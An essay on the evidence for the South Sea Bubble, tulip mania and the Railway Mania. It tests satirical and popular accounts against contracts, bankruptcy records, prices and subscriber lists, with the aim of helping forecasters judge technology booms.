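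Odlyzko (2020), in *An undertaking of great advantage, but nobody to know what it is*, found that Mackay had basically copied the story from John Oldmixon's history of England, published in 1735, fifteen years after the event. The company's name dates from the boom, since the magazine *Mercurius Politicus* included it in a list of projects in June 1720 and another magazine reprinted the list in July. But Odlyzko cites no advertisement for the company and no investor in it, and the London press was almost uniformly scornful of new projects that summer.

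The story has a stranger collecting £2 deposits on his first morning, which doesn't fit the way promoters raised money either. They usually began by selling permits, often for a shilling each, that gave the buyer the right to subscribe later. They collected sums like £2 a share weeks afterward, if the project got that far, and by then the shareholders had held meetings and known bankers were looking after the money.

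A real hoax probably contributed to the story. In December 1719 the *Daily Post* advertised permits, at a shilling each, for an "extraordinary scheme" for a new insurance company. The advertisement named no promoters and gave no details. Several hundred permits sold on Christmas Eve. Two days later the paper printed a notice that offered refunds and explained that six people had wanted to show how easily they could fool the public. The man who took the money had signed the receipts with a name made from their initials.

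The hoax is unusual among the satires because it came with a count of the people who paid. Several hundred risked a shilling, about the price of a dozen cups of coffee, on a vague plan in a line of business with good prospects. This doesn't show that they would have risked £2 or paid for a company with no stated purpose.

Odlyzko concludes that the company in the Cornhill story likely never existed, but doesn't think the story misrepresents the mood of the time. On June 8, 1720, the *Daily Post* ran a genuine advertisement for a company to carry on "a thing that will turn to the advantage of the concerned." Three days later the *London Journal* reported that two or three promoters had closed their offices and left with five or six hundred pounds each. A forecaster can fairly use 1720 as evidence that some promoters concealed their plans and some ran off with the money. The Cornhill story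 adds nothing to that evidence, and nobody knows how common either practice was.

Modern writers still repeat the story as fact, and they are still exaggerating it. Mind Matters, a technology commentary site, wrote in 2021 that the promoter sold all of the stock, but in Mackay's account he sold a fifth of it.

Historians know of almost 200 projects from the boom, including 88 announced in June 1720, but have no systematic record of what happened to them. Acheson and colleagues (2023) report in *The anatomy of a bubble company* that only two major newly incorporated companies, both insurers, survived beyond 1720. That would imply a very high failure rate, but it can't be used as a fraud rate. The Bubble Act, which became law in June 1720, outlawed most new companies, so honest ventures closed along with dishonest ones.

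### What the bankruptcy records show

William Stukeley witnessed the South Sea crash and wrote in September 1720 of "thousands of families ruined," but he had no means of counting them. The National Archives' *The South Sea Bubble of 1720* quotes this line in its account of a crash that hit nearly every level of society.

In "The Myths of the South Sea Bubble" (2002), the historian Julian Hoppit looked for measures of economic disruption that didn't depend on contemporaries' impressions. According to Paul's summary of the article in *The South Sea Bubble and the Erasure of Slavery and Impressment* (2021), bankruptcies and other indicators show that the disruption was neither severe nor prolonged. Hoppit complained that in earlier histories "contemporary lamentations of the Bubble have been taken at face value."

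Paul, in *Politicians and Public Reaction to the South Sea Bubble*, offers a reason for the exaggeration. Towns including Lancaster and York petitioned Parliament for relief and for the punishment of the South Sea Company's directors. Lancaster's petition complained of a "general Deadness in all Sorts of Business." Parliament could confiscate the directors' fortunes, so a town that described itself as ruined could hope to receive some of the money, and petitions took little effort to write. People who had made money, or had never owned shares, had no reason to write one. A forecaster should therefore give the petitions little weight as measures of damage, but the incentive to exaggerate doesn't prove that business in Lancaster was healthy.

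Hoppit's measures have limits. English law at the time allowed only traders to go bankrupt, so a landowner who lost a fortune in South Sea stock would not appear in the bankruptcy figures. Madarasz also cites Hoppit's article for the finding that suicides in London in 1721 were 40 percent above trend. Suicides in one city can vary a good deal from year to year, and some of the increase may have had other causes, but the increase fits poorly with the idea that only a few reckless speculators suffered. The records point to a sharp crash that ruined some people and did limited harm to the economy as a whole.

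### How to read a satire

A satire is good evidence of what people were arguing about and what readers would recognize. Nobody would have bought a print of traders meeting in an inn unless they knew that traders met in inns. The most useful details are often those the satirist didn't need for the moral. A satirist who wants to show craftsmen behaving irrationally gains nothing by giving them journeymen and large workshops, so those details are more trustworthy than the frenzy the satire describes.

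Beckmann's list of noblemen, chimney sweeps and maidservants is a way of saying "everyone," so it can't be used to estimate how many people traded. To work out what share of people traded, or what share of traders were ruined, a historian also needs to count the people who stayed out of the market and those who got out safely, and the satirists weren't interested in either group.

Satirists also leave out whatever their audience doesn't find shameful or funny. The South Sea Company shipped enslaved Africans to Spanish America. Paul reports 48 transatlantic voyages up to 1720, carrying an estimated 15,901 people, of whom just over 3,000 died on the way. None of this trade appears in the satires Paul discusses, and a well-known set of playing cards about the Bubble shows only two black people, both servants. The omission still misleads readers. The jacket of a 2020 history of the Bubble describes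 a company with almost no ships, which suits the story of an empty scheme but contradicts the shipping records.

There is nevertheless a good case that the satirists were informed observers. Goldgar traces many of the Dutch songs and pamphlets to amateur literary societies, and some members of such societies were interested in tulips, so the writers may well have known traders personally. According to Christie's catalogue entry for the first dialogue, Gaergoedt explains how private groups of dealers, known as colleges, bought and sold bulbs, and the pamphlet dates the start of the crisis to February 3, 1637. The third dialogue is titled *Register van de prijsen der bloemen* ("Register of the prices of flowers"). Such claims are more useful than the moralizing because someone can check them against contracts, but until someone does, they are one person's figures. Price (2008), in a review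 of Goldgar's book, notes that much of the evidence for extravagant prices comes from a single pamphlet's report of one auction.

Historians disagree about how well English pamphleteers understood the market. Paul finds that many contemporary sources hardly mention finance and that the analysis they do contain is often wrong. Shea (2007), in *Financial market analysis can go mad*, studied the subscription terms for South Sea shares, which let buyers pay in installments and, in effect, abandon the purchase by defaulting. Shea concludes from company records and pamphlets that people understood those terms. Both can be right, because a writer could know what a contract allowed without knowing why the price had collapsed. Pamphlets are therefore better evidence for the rules of the trade than for the causes of the crash.

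Historians can also be too suspicious. Lists of the projects of 1720 include three for building or emptying toilets. John Carswell, who wrote the standard history of the Bubble, dismissed their advertisements as jokes that had fooled only historians. Odlyzko thinks they may have been real, since most people at the time took them seriously and a city without modern sewers had an obvious use for such companies.

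## What contracts and court records show about tulip mania

Notaries recorded tulip deals too, usually because a buyer and a seller had fallen out. Goldgar describes a dispute over a sale on the evening of Friday, February 6, 1637, at the Menniste Bruyloft, a tavern in Amsterdam. Andries de Busscher, a Haarlem cooper, offered a pound of Switsers, a red and yellow tulip. Joost van Cuyck bought them for 1,100 guilders, about the price of a reasonably nice house. He shook hands, paid for drinks and gave two shillings to the poor, the usual signs of a settled bargain. Each man also asked the other for security. By the next morning Van Cuyck didn't like De Busscher's guarantor and said he needed to think. A tulip sale in Haarlem had gone badly on February 3, and the news had evidently just reached him.

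### Promises to pay in June

De Busscher couldn't hand over the bulbs in February because they were in the ground, so Van Cuyck didn't yet have to pay. The delay also protected buyers, since nobody could tell a valuable tulip from a cheap one by its bulb. A careful buyer saw the plant in flower in the spring and then watched the seller dig it up.

*Tulipmania* (Garber 1989) describes separate trades in rare and common bulbs. Traders sold rare bulbs one at a time, and weight mattered because a heavier bulb had more offsets, the buds that grow into new bulbs. They sold common bulbs by the pound or by the thousand azen (about 50 grams). Common bulbs entered the speculation only in November 1636, when dealers were already meeting in taverns in groups called colleges. There the buyer paid "wine money" of 2.5 percent of the price, up to a maximum of three guilders, and neither side put down a deposit,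 so a buyer with only three guilders could promise to pay a thousand.

Suppose a grower sells a bulb to a baker for 100 guilders, the baker sells it to a brewer for 300, and the brewer sells it to a merchant for 600, all payable in June. On paper, the baker has made 200 guilders and the brewer 300. In February the bulb's price falls to 50 and the merchant refuses to pay. If the brewer and the baker then refuse too, they lose their 500 guilders of paper profit, but nobody has spent anything except wine money, and the grower still has the bulb. Gaergoedt, the trader in the Haarlem satires, is in much the same position as the baker. In the translation in UMass Dartmouth's *Tulipmania Tulip Speculation and Crash 1637* (2016), he boasts of a 60,000-guilder profit but has only letters from his buyers.

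The chain unwinds this cleanly only if everyone in it defaults. If the grower can make the baker pay but the baker can't make the brewer pay, the baker spends 100 guilders on a bulb worth 50. People who had bought bulbs for cash the previous summer, or had already spent their expected profits, could also lose money. Goldgar says in *Tulip mania* that she never found a chain of more than five buyers, so a single default could not have spread very far.

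Some sellers tried for years to collect their money. A Haarlem gardener named Pieter Jacobsz showed his brother-in-law a prized tulip called a Gouda and admitted that he still hadn't paid for it. Goldgar recounts that the seller pursued the brother-in-law after Jacobsz died, and that the matter was still in dispute in 1645.

The authorities took more than a year to settle these disputes. On February 24, 1637, delegates of the tulip traders proposed that buyers honor contracts made by the end of November but have the right to cancel later ones for 10 percent of the price. The authorities didn't adopt the plan. In April the States of Holland, the provincial assembly, suspended all the contracts, and in May 1638 Haarlem let buyers cancel for 3.5 percent. A buyer who had promised 1,100 guilders could cancel for 38.50. Garber says that many cities followed Haarlem's example, and that few buyers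 paid even these sums.

### Who traded and who went bankrupt

Goldgar went through the archives of several towns looking for the names of people who bought or sold tulips.

| Town | Traders found | Population | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haarlem | about 285 | 42,000 | 0.7% |
| Amsterdam | 60 | 120,000 | 0.05% |
| Enkhuizen | 25 | 22,000 | 0.1% |

Goldgar calls these counts underestimates, especially in Amsterdam, where the judicial evidence has not survived. The counts probably also miss more of the poorer traders than the richer ones. A seller had reason to send a notary to a merchant who owed 1,000 guilders, but two weavers who bet a few guilders in a tavern might leave no record.

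The claim that everyone traded tulips would be false even if Goldgar missed most of the traders. If households in Haarlem, the center of the trade, averaged four or five people, the known traders came from at most about 3 percent of households. If she missed nine traders out of ten, roughly two-thirds of households still took no part.

Most of the people Goldgar found were merchants and master craftsmen, and many were relatives, neighbors or members of the same church. Only 37 spent large sums, which Goldgar defines as more than 400 guilders in one article and more than 300 in another. Nearly all 37 were wealthy. One Amsterdam merchant who was considering tulips in November 1636 bought 12,000 guilders' worth of other goods that month and paid half up front.

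In *Tulip mania*, Goldgar reports finding no one bankrupted by the crash. In her other article, she writes more cautiously that the records are patchy and that a few traders did go bankrupt in the late 1630s, most of them probably for other reasons. Tulip traders appear in these records more often as bidders for the houses of bankrupt people than as bankrupts themselves. The painter Jan van Goyen, the best-known supposed victim, died bankrupt in 1656, nearly twenty years after the crash, and Price notes that he had lost money on land as well as tulips.

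Goldgar also rejects the story that ruined traders drowned themselves in canals, which appears in Deborah Moggach's novel *Tulip Fever*. Families had a reason to hide suicides, so the absence of records is weaker evidence here than it is for bankruptcies, which creditors had a reason to report. Poor people's losses would also be hard to find in the records. Goldgar accepts that some artisans may have been in difficulty, as songs of the time suggest, but she found no sign that city governments or the church were worried about it.

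Evidence of the prolonged depression that Malkiel described is also missing. According to Goldgar, most economic historians agree that nearly every area of the Dutch economy kept growing until the middle of the century.

### What the prices show

Garber asked whether the prices were as absurd as the satirists claimed. The most valuable tulips had striking patterns caused by a virus, and growers could reproduce a pattern only from a bulb's offsets. A new variety was therefore rare at first and became cheaper as growers multiplied it. An owner could still gain while the price per bulb fell. If a grower's stock doubled in a year and the price fell by a quarter, the stock was worth 50 percent more. In the 1980s, growers in the Netherlands still paid high prices for new varieties, and a small quantity of prototype lily bulbs sold for a million guilders, or about $480,000.

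For three rare tulips, Garber had prices from both the peak and several years later.

| Bulb | February 5, 1637 (guilders) | 1642 or 1643 (guilders) | Annual rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Admiral | 700 | 210 | 24% |
| Admirael van der Eyck | 1,345 | 220 | 36% |
| General Rotgans | 805 | 138 | 35% |

The average rate is 32 percent. Four prized tulips of the early eighteenth century, when there was no tulip mania, declined at an average rate of 28.5 percent. Garber's rates are continuously compounded, so 32 percent means a fall of about 27 percent over a year. If the bulbs of 1637 lost value at the later rate once the crash was over, the crash accounts only for the extra decline:

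5 × (0.32 − 0.285) = 0.175, and 1 − e^(−0.175) ≈ 0.16

Garber concludes that the crash cut the price of rare bulbs by 16 percent at most.

That limit is much less secure than it looks. Garber's eighteenth-century average comes from four bulbs whose rates of decline ranged from 19 to 40 percent, and two prices five years apart can't show what happened in between. Admirael van der Eyck could have lost half its value in February 1637, then fallen by 20 percent a year, and still ended at 220 guilders. A decline of 20 percent a year is a continuous rate of about 22 percent, which is within the range of Garber's four bulbs. His comparison shows that a steep fall over many years is normal for a rare tulip, but it can't rule out a severe crash.

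Garber could not explain the price swings in common bulbs. Half a pound of Witte Croonen cost 64 guilders in January 1637 and an average of 1,668 on February 5, a 26-fold rise. The next known price is 37.50 guilders, from 1642. Working backward from that price at a normal rate of decline, Garber estimated that the price had fallen in the crash to about 84 guilders, a twentieth of the peak. He accepted that this surge and collapse might have been a bubble.

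Garber (1990), in *Famous First Bubbles*, played down the trade in common bulbs as a winter pastime for tavern regulars with almost no wealth. The sale at the Menniste Bruyloft doesn't fit this description. Switsers were common bulbs, but De Busscher came from a family of art collectors and had a tulip named after him.

Many of Garber's peak prices come from the satirical dialogues, so the price evidence isn't independent of the hostile sources. In the dialogues' favor, many of the same prices appear in a separate list from an auction held in Alkmaar on February 5 for the orphaned children of Wouter Winckel. But according to *Tulipmania 1637*, Smant's critical survey of the evidence, no official document confirms that list. Smant adds that many of the prices Garber assigned to January 2 and February 5 have no known date. The 26-fold rise may therefore have taken longer than a month. It also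 isn't clear that any of the Alkmaar buyers paid, and if none did, the auction prices are weak evidence of what the bulbs were worth.

Smant left out the undated prices and combined the rest into an index, with the Alkmaar auction set at 100. The index rises from 29 at the end of 1634 to 47 in August 1636, then averages about 70 between November and February, with individual readings from 7 to 180. It is erratic because it mixes unlike bulbs, but it still shows a substantial rise, though not the smooth peak and collapse in popular charts.

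The fall in prices is even harder to observe. Garber cites a drop in the price of Switsers from 0.17 guilders per aas on February 5 to 0.11 in contracts dated February 6 and 9. But Van Cuyck's price of 1,100 guilders for an Amsterdam pound (10,240 azen) also comes to about 0.11. Smant explains that later prices in the published data repeat the one from February 6, partly because a historian used the dates of notaries' documents instead of the dates of sales. Garber's evidence of a crash therefore probably comes from a price Van Cuyck agreed to before he had heard about the crash.

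The buyers' behavior is better evidence that prices fell. Adriaen Jansz, a spice merchant in Alkmaar, said that none of the buyers who had signed contracts with him had collected their bulbs or paid. Buyers don't abandon bulbs worth more than they promised to pay, so prices must have fallen below what many contracts specified, though nobody can say how far.

### Were the buyers bound to pay?

The economist Earl Thompson (2007) argues in *The tulipmania* that there was no bubble because the high prices were not really prices for bulbs. In his account, buyers who had already lost money worked with public officials to get out of their contracts. This turned firm promises to buy into options, which let the buyer buy at a fixed price but don't require it.

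A worked contract shows why that would push up the quoted price. Suppose a bulb has a 10 percent chance of being worth 550 guilders in June and is otherwise worth 50, so that its average value is 100. A buyer who is bound to pay should agree to about 100 guilders. Now suppose the buyer can cancel for 3.5 percent of the agreed price, K. The fair price is the one at which the expected gain from taking a valuable bulb equals the expected cost of canceling:

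0.1 × (550 − K) = 0.9 × 0.035 × K, so K ≈ 418

The quoted price has quadrupled, although the bulb is the same. If buyers later have to sign firm contracts again, the price will return to 100 and the market will appear to have crashed.

The argument could explain part of the rise, but it does not easily explain the 26-fold jump in Witte Croonen. A seller always receives at least the cancellation fee, so the fair price can't exceed the bulb's average value divided by the fee as a share of the price. With the 10 percent fee that traders proposed in February 1637, turning a firm contract into an option could raise the price tenfold at most. Haarlem didn't set the 3.5 percent fee until May 1638, more than a year after the boom. Even at 3.5 percent, a 26-fold rise would make sense only if buyers expected to complete fewer than one purchase in 250. Traders who expected to escape without any fee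 could have agreed to almost any price, but then their prices would be very weak evidence of what tulips were worth.

Smant objects more directly that only one explicit option contract from the period seems to be known, and that sellers took many defaulting buyers to court. The traders at the Menniste Bruyloft don't seem to have thought they were dealing in options either, since De Busscher wanted security for the full 1,100 guilders. Some evidence does support Thompson. Traders sometimes paid a penalty to cancel a deal, and Dutch edicts had long let buyers repudiate certain sales of shares that the seller didn't own, though it isn't clear that those edicts covered tulips.

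### The case for a real crisis

Critics say the revisionists have explained away too much. In *Tulip Mania, Not a Myth* (FEE, 2018), Doug French cites the price of Witte Croonen bulbs, lawsuits that lasted for years and a doubling of bankruptcies in Amsterdam between 1635 and 1637.

French is right that Goldgar's findings about who traded tulips don't settle whether there was a bubble, because a few hundred prosperous people can push a price far too high. In its description of Goldgar's book, the Chicago Distribution Center accepts that there was a speculative bubble in tulips in the 1630s. But French states as fact that the price of Witte Croonen bulbs fell to a twentieth of its peak within a week, which is Garber's estimate based on a price from five years later.

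The bankruptcy figure comes from French's thesis research, and the article gives no yearly counts, so a reader can't tell whether the doubling involved a handful of cases or hundreds. Plague is an obvious alternative cause. It struck the Netherlands between 1635 and 1637 and, by Smant's figures, killed 10 to 30 percent of the people in cities including Amsterdam and Haarlem. Deaths on that scale would have left businesses without owners, customers or anyone to repay their debts.

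The timing also fits French's argument poorly. Most payments for bulbs sold that winter fell due in June 1637, so bankruptcies caused by the tulip trade should be concentrated in the second half of that year and in 1638. Haarlem would be a better place to look for them than Amsterdam, because Goldgar found almost five times as many traders there in a much smaller population. Checking bankrupts' names against a list of traders would be better still. Goldgar's work comes closest to this and gives French little support, although gaps in the records mean that some ruined traders could be missing.

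There is less disagreement about the lawsuits than French suggests. Goldgar describes a long and bitter conflict over unpaid contracts and argues that the damage was to trust, which a trading society living on credit depended on. Price notes that some of the people involved were Mennonites, a Protestant sect with a reputation for keeping their word, which made the broken promises more shocking. Bankruptcy counts would not measure this loss of trust.

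Since Goldgar's book came out in 2007, economists have mostly reanalyzed prices that were already published. Her search of the archives still appears to be the fullest, so a systematic study of Haarlem's bankruptcies could change the current account of tulip mania.

### Tulips as a comparison for technology

Archival records mostly refute the claim that the whole country traded tulips, and entirely refute the claim that the crash ruined the country. The steep rise in common bulb prices and buyers' refusal to pay are much better supported, though the size of the fall in prices is uncertain. How far rare bulb prices fell remains an open question.

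Tulip mania doesn't belong in a reference class for investment in a productive technology. Growers had already planted the common bulbs when the price jumped, so the boom could hardly draw land or labor from other uses, as Garber points out. It left no infrastructure such as railways or power stations, and forecasters can't use it to judge whether people will keep using a technology after its investors have lost money. Kindleberger's 1978 history of manias omitted tulip mania from its detailed cases because the episode was too isolated and lacked the monetary features that came with banking.

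The hyacinth boom of the 1730s is a closer match. By 1739, some of those bulbs sold for about a tenth of their 1735 price. A forecaster could learn something from the two episodes about markets in which people can promise money they don't have.

Removing tulips would change a typical base rate only slightly. If a forecaster has ten booms and seven crashed, including tulips, dropping tulips lowers the crash rate from 70 to 67 percent. The estimated severity changes a little more. If tulips are counted as a 95 percent fall, the popular figure, and prices fell by an average of 60 percent in the other six crashes, dropping tulips lowers the average fall from 65 to 60 percent. The 95 percent figure is an estimate for a single variety of common bulb.

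## What share prices and company accounts show about the Railway Mania

Unlike tulip mania, the Railway Mania paid for lasting construction, and it left much better records. Newspapers printed share prices every week, companies announced dividends, and Parliament published lists of the people who had promised to pay for new lines. Historians who have studied these records agree that shareholders did badly but disagree about whether they should have known better.

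### Paying for a railway in installments

Anyone who wanted to build a railway needed an act of Parliament, which let the company force landowners to sell and limited its shareholders' liability. Promoters had to submit their plans, with a contract listing the subscribers, by November 30 for Parliament to consider them the following year. According to *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012), the subscribers had paid 10 percent of the price of their shares and jointly promised three-quarters of the company's capital.

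Someone who subscribed for a £50 share put down £5. If Parliament approved the line, the company collected the other £45 through "calls" on its shareholders, typically for a few pounds every few months.

Small changes in a railway's prospects therefore had large effects on its share price. Suppose investors value a fully paid share at £55. The partly paid share, with £45 still owing, is then worth £10, so a 10 percent rise has doubled the subscriber's money. If a fully paid share is worth only £45, the partly paid one is worth nothing. If the fully paid share falls to £40, the partly paid one has a negative value, and some owners did pay other people to take their shares and the calls that came with them. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that this arrangement amplified the boom, because investors could back many schemes with small deposits, and that the later calls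 helped push prices down.

### The boom, the fall and the dividends

For an earlier paper, *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012), Campbell collected weekly share prices for the railways already running in 1843 and for the 22 largest companies in other industries.

| | January 1843 | August 8, 1845 | End of 1850 | 1850, including dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established railways | 1,000 | 1,717 | 734 | 1,067 |
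| Other large companies | 1,000 | 1,158 | 1,126 | 1,566 |

Railway shares fell 57 percent from their peak. An investor who bought them in January 1843, well before the peak, earned only about 7 percent over eight years, including dividends, while non-railway companies returned 57 percent.

Parliament kept approving lines after share prices began to fall. It authorized 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845, 4,538 in 1846 and 1,354 in 1847, according to Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. In 1850 it authorized eight miles. Companies built only about half of the mileage approved during the Mania, but the network still grew from about 2,200 miles in 1844 to 6,600 in 1850. Spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, two years after share prices peaked. That was around 7 percent of GDP, according to an essay by Odlyzko reprinted in Mauldin (2012), *It Can Be Done!*.

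Dividends also peaked in 1847. Campbell finds that the established railways paid an average of 4.4 percent on paid-up capital at the start of 1843, 7.3 percent in July 1847 and 2.9 percent by the end of 1850. Many investors had hoped for 10 percent, while government bonds paid about 3 percent.

The new lines cost more and earned less than promoters had promised. Odlyzko (2012) reports in *The Railway Mania* that promoters typically promised a cost of £20,000 a mile and yearly revenue of £2,000 a mile, or 10 percent of the cost. Construction cost 50 to 100 percent more than that, and the new lines seem to have taken in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. At the midpoints of those ranges, £35,000 and £1,250, yearly revenue would have been less than 4 percent of the cost before the company paid for coal or wages. The East Anglian Railway's revenue was a similar share of its cost. The line cost £18,342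 a mile instead of £8,786, and as late as 1855 it was taking in £687 a mile instead of £1,070.

Trains got busier between 1847 and 1850. Receipts at the ten largest railways rose by 44 percent, but their mileage rose by 110 percent, so revenue per mile fell by nearly a third.

### "The Glenmutchkin Railway" and the real thing

William Aytoun published his satire in October 1845, hoping to warn the public. Odlyzko considers it only a slight exaggeration and recommends it as an introduction to how promoters worked.

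| | In the story | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters | Two friends who detest work | Mostly merchants, manufacturers and gentlemen, who put up 18.5 percent of the capital for their own schemes |
| Deposit | £1 on a £20 share | 5 percent just before the Mania, 10 percent during it |
| In Parliament | An opponent finds 73 errors in the plans and the scheme fails | About 800 schemes met the November 1845 deadline, and Parliament passed 272 railway bills in the next session |
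| Later calls | None, because the company folds | Years of calls on the lines that went ahead |

Aytoun was right about the procedure and unfair to the typical promoter, though the records of committee members cover less than half of the schemes by value. He wasn't always exaggerating, since a newspaper reported that followers of the Duke of Montrose and the Marquis of Breadalbane, who backed competing Highland lines, had come to blows.

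The story is most misleading about how people lost money. Investors in the Glenmutchkin stood to lose their £1 deposits and perhaps a share of the company's debts. If Parliament had approved the line, they would have owed another £19 a share. The great losses of the late 1840s came from real companies that finished and ran their railways but had too few passengers. Aytoun could hardly have known that in 1845, but a reader who took his story as a guide to the Mania would look for the danger in sham companies.

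### Who bought the shares

Satirists and later historians described the Mania as full of investors who were widows, clergymen and penniless clerks. Campbell and Turner checked this against two lists of subscribers that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. Women and clergymen had promised 1.2 percent of the capital, merchants 30.7 percent, and gentlemen, officers and nobles 34.3 percent. Fewer than 3,300 people who subscribed both early in the boom and near its peak had promised almost half of the money.

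The 1.2 percent figure is probably too low, because the 1846 list, which covers the peak, includes only people who subscribed at least £2,000 to a scheme. The 1845 list had no minimum, and the average unmarried woman on it had subscribed £632 in total, so most women like her would be missing from the 1846 list. Women and clergymen made up 7.4 percent of the people on the 1845 list but promised only 2 percent of the money. The satirists were wrong about who paid for the railways, but losing £600 could still have ruined a family.

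Both lists also record only the original subscribers, who may have sold their shares before the calls arrived. Campbell and Turner partly fill this gap with shareholder registers from the Great Western Railway for 1843, 1845 and 1848. They define losers as people who bought after February 1843 and still held shares in February 1848. Losers far outnumbered gainers. After allowing for other differences, women had a 51 percent probability of being losers, compared with 42 percent for men. Merchants were more likely to have sold in time.

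The lists are also evidence against the theory that wealthy Londoners, with the government's help, used the Mania to swindle middle-class investors in the provinces. *The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (2003) attributes this theory to the accounting scholar Robert Bryer. Campbell and Turner found that directors of established railways had promised 15.3 percent of the capital. Members of the committees promoting new lines did no better than other investors on the first day of trading, and they tended to pick schemes that did worse in the long run. The directors of established railways chose somewhat better than average, but that looks more like the result of knowing the business than of a plot to swindle others.

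None of this shows that investors were right to buy. In *Who Invests during Bubbles?* (2012), his announcement of the paper, Turner wrote that investors "were not naïve or irrational," but the paper measures their experience, which isn't the same as good judgment. It also doesn't settle whether the Mania was a bubble.

### Could investors have known?

Campbell argues from share prices that investors were rational. Paying a high price for a share relative to its dividend (a low dividend yield) can be reasonable if the dividend is about to rise. Among the established railways, lower yields did go with faster dividend growth over the next two years, but by the fourth and fifth years the relationship had reversed.

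Campbell then compared railways with other companies in each of 417 weeks, allowing for risk and size. Railways were significantly overpriced in 80 weeks judging by current dividends alone, in none after allowing for the next two years of dividend growth, and in 41 after allowing for six years of growth. Campbell calls this myopic rationality, meaning that investors sensibly priced what they could foresee but couldn't see far ahead.

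Suppose investors want a 4 percent return, and a share will pay £4 next year, £5 the year after and £6 from then on. The share is worth about £147. If the dividend instead stays at £6 for only one year and then drops to £3 for good, the share is worth about £80. An investor who sees only the first three payments can't tell the two cases apart.

The test uses the dividends companies later paid as a stand-in for what investors expected, so it can't separate a good forecast from a lucky one. It also covers only railways that were paying dividends, which leaves out the new lines because they had none to pay. Campbell shows that shares in the new lines were cheaper, relative to the capital paid in, than shares in established ones, but they could still have been much too expensive.

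Odlyzko's evidence concerns traffic. In 1838, the promoters of the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway forecast passenger revenue of £82,600 a year, and in 1844–45 the line took in £82,300. Several other forecasts from the 1830s were also accurate. But during the Mania, people believed that railways attracted far more passengers than anyone had predicted. Forecasters in the 1830s had already assumed that a railway would carry many more people than the coaches it replaced, so investors who expected traffic to exceed the forecasts were in effect counting the same growth twice.

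Published statistics showed that the average railway journey in the year to mid-1845 was only about 15 miles. Investors nevertheless poured money into "direct" lines, which joined distant cities by the shortest route and bypassed the towns between them. The science writer Dionysius Lardner explained the mistake in print in late 1846. That was too late to help people who had subscribed in 1845, but most of the construction money was still unspent.

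The two sides agree on the losses and the poor returns from new lines, but disagree about whether an investor in 1845 could reasonably have predicted that dividends would collapse after 1847. Campbell thinks not, because the potato blight, the severity of the later slump and the number of lines Parliament would approve were hard to foresee. Odlyzko thinks public traffic figures were enough to predict it.

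Campbell and Turner know who subscribed but not what those people believed about traffic. Odlyzko documents what newspapers and promoters were saying, but doesn't show that ordinary investors had seen the figures and understood them. He also describes most investors as new to shares without giving a count. Campbell and Turner found that at least 31 percent of Scottish subscribers already owned bank shares, and that these people had promised 44 percent of the Scottish money. Most subscribers could still have been new to shares, but it is less likely that newcomers promised most of the money. Letters or private calculations from 1845 that gave expected traffic and dividends would do more to settle the argument than another price index.

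The critics' mistakes make the investors' mistakes more excusable. *The Times* attacked the Mania from July 1845, but it mainly warned that the country would run out of money. It predicted that the deposits due to the government in early 1846 would reach £35 million and disrupt the financial system. They came to about £15 million and were paid smoothly. *The Times* was also as mistaken as the investors about direct lines, the railways' worst problem. If a newspaper determined to find fault with the railways missed this problem, an investor could reasonably have missed it too. Odlyzko has shown that the evidence existed, but not that a careful investor would have known to look for it.

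### Hudson and the memory of fraud

Popular accounts give much of the blame to George Hudson, the "Railway King," who controlled several large companies. In early 1849 investigators showed that he had falsified accounts and stolen from shareholders. By then, railway shares had been falling for more than three years.

Odlyzko argues that dishonest accounts hid the low returns for a while but didn't cause them. In one common trick, directors counted revenue from the open part of a branch but paid no dividends on the branch's shares until all of it had opened. For example, a profitable 100-mile railway that was building another 200 miles, and had opened 150 of them, could count revenue from all 250 working miles while paying dividends on the capital for only 150. Shareholders sometimes openly approved such tricks. The tricks also weaken Campbell's test a little, because an investor who correctly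 predicted the 1847 dividend may have been predicting what directors would choose to pay rather than what the railway would earn.

Charlotte Brontë had her savings in the York and North Midland, one of Hudson's companies. Her £50 shares rose to £120, then fell to £20. Hudson's conduct probably contributed to the fall, but Campbell reports that a committee of inquiry in 1849 found a more basic problem. The parts of the network that Parliament had authorized before the Mania were earning 7 percent, while those authorized in 1845 were earning 0.6 percent and those authorized in 1846 less than 0.1 percent. Some of these branches were new and may have improved later, but at the time they were lowering the returns of an otherwise profitable railway.

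Historians have often repeated claims of widespread fraud without checking them. Odlyzko cites a study by A. J. Arnold and Sean McCartney, who followed up about three dozen claims that railways had faked their profits and found all of them inadequately supported. In 15 cases the reference was wrong. Odlyzko thinks Arnold and McCartney were too skeptical, because there is good evidence of false accounting at some companies that Hudson didn't run.

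Odlyzko suggests that fraud became the main story because a brash, newly rich villain spared shareholders from thinking about their own mistakes. People also had good reason to be suspicious, since they knew that railway companies bribed landowners and sent surveyors trespassing across private land. Some had been hearing about false accounts for years. In the 1830s, the pamphleteer Richard Cort claimed that the railways' profits were invented. He was silent during the Mania, then published again after Hudson's exposure, saying events had proved him right. But the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, one of his targets, had been paying dividends of 9 to 10 percent for years.

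### Mackay and the railway newspapers

Charles Mackay, whose book did much to spread the stories of the tulips and the South Sea, edited the *Glasgow Argus* from September 1844 until mid-1847. Odlyzko (2012) read the newspaper's editorials from those years for *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*. On October 2, 1845, the newspaper dismissed comparisons with the South Sea Bubble and saw "no reason whatever to fear for any legitimate railway speculation." By the end of November, Campbell's index was 18 percent below its August peak.

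Odlyzko infers that Mackay wrote the unsigned editorials. The inference is strong because Mackay's contract gave him one reporter and no deputy, and the paper could hardly afford outside contributors. Mackay let readers see the other side, reprinting several warnings from *The Times* and praising Aytoun's story as "very graphic and humorous." In a September 1845 editorial, the writer said he owned no railway shares. The *Argus* had a circulation of about 800, so it can't have moved the market much, but its editorials show that a man who had written a book about manias failed to recognize a bigger one while it was happening.

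Mackay revised the book in 1852, when the losses were still recent. He mentioned the Railway Mania only in a footnote, where he wrote that the South Sea scheme had been the greatest British example of such infatuation until 1845 and that the first edition had come out before the railway boom. He didn't mention his editorials. A list of manias taken from the book therefore omits the largest one of Mackay's lifetime.

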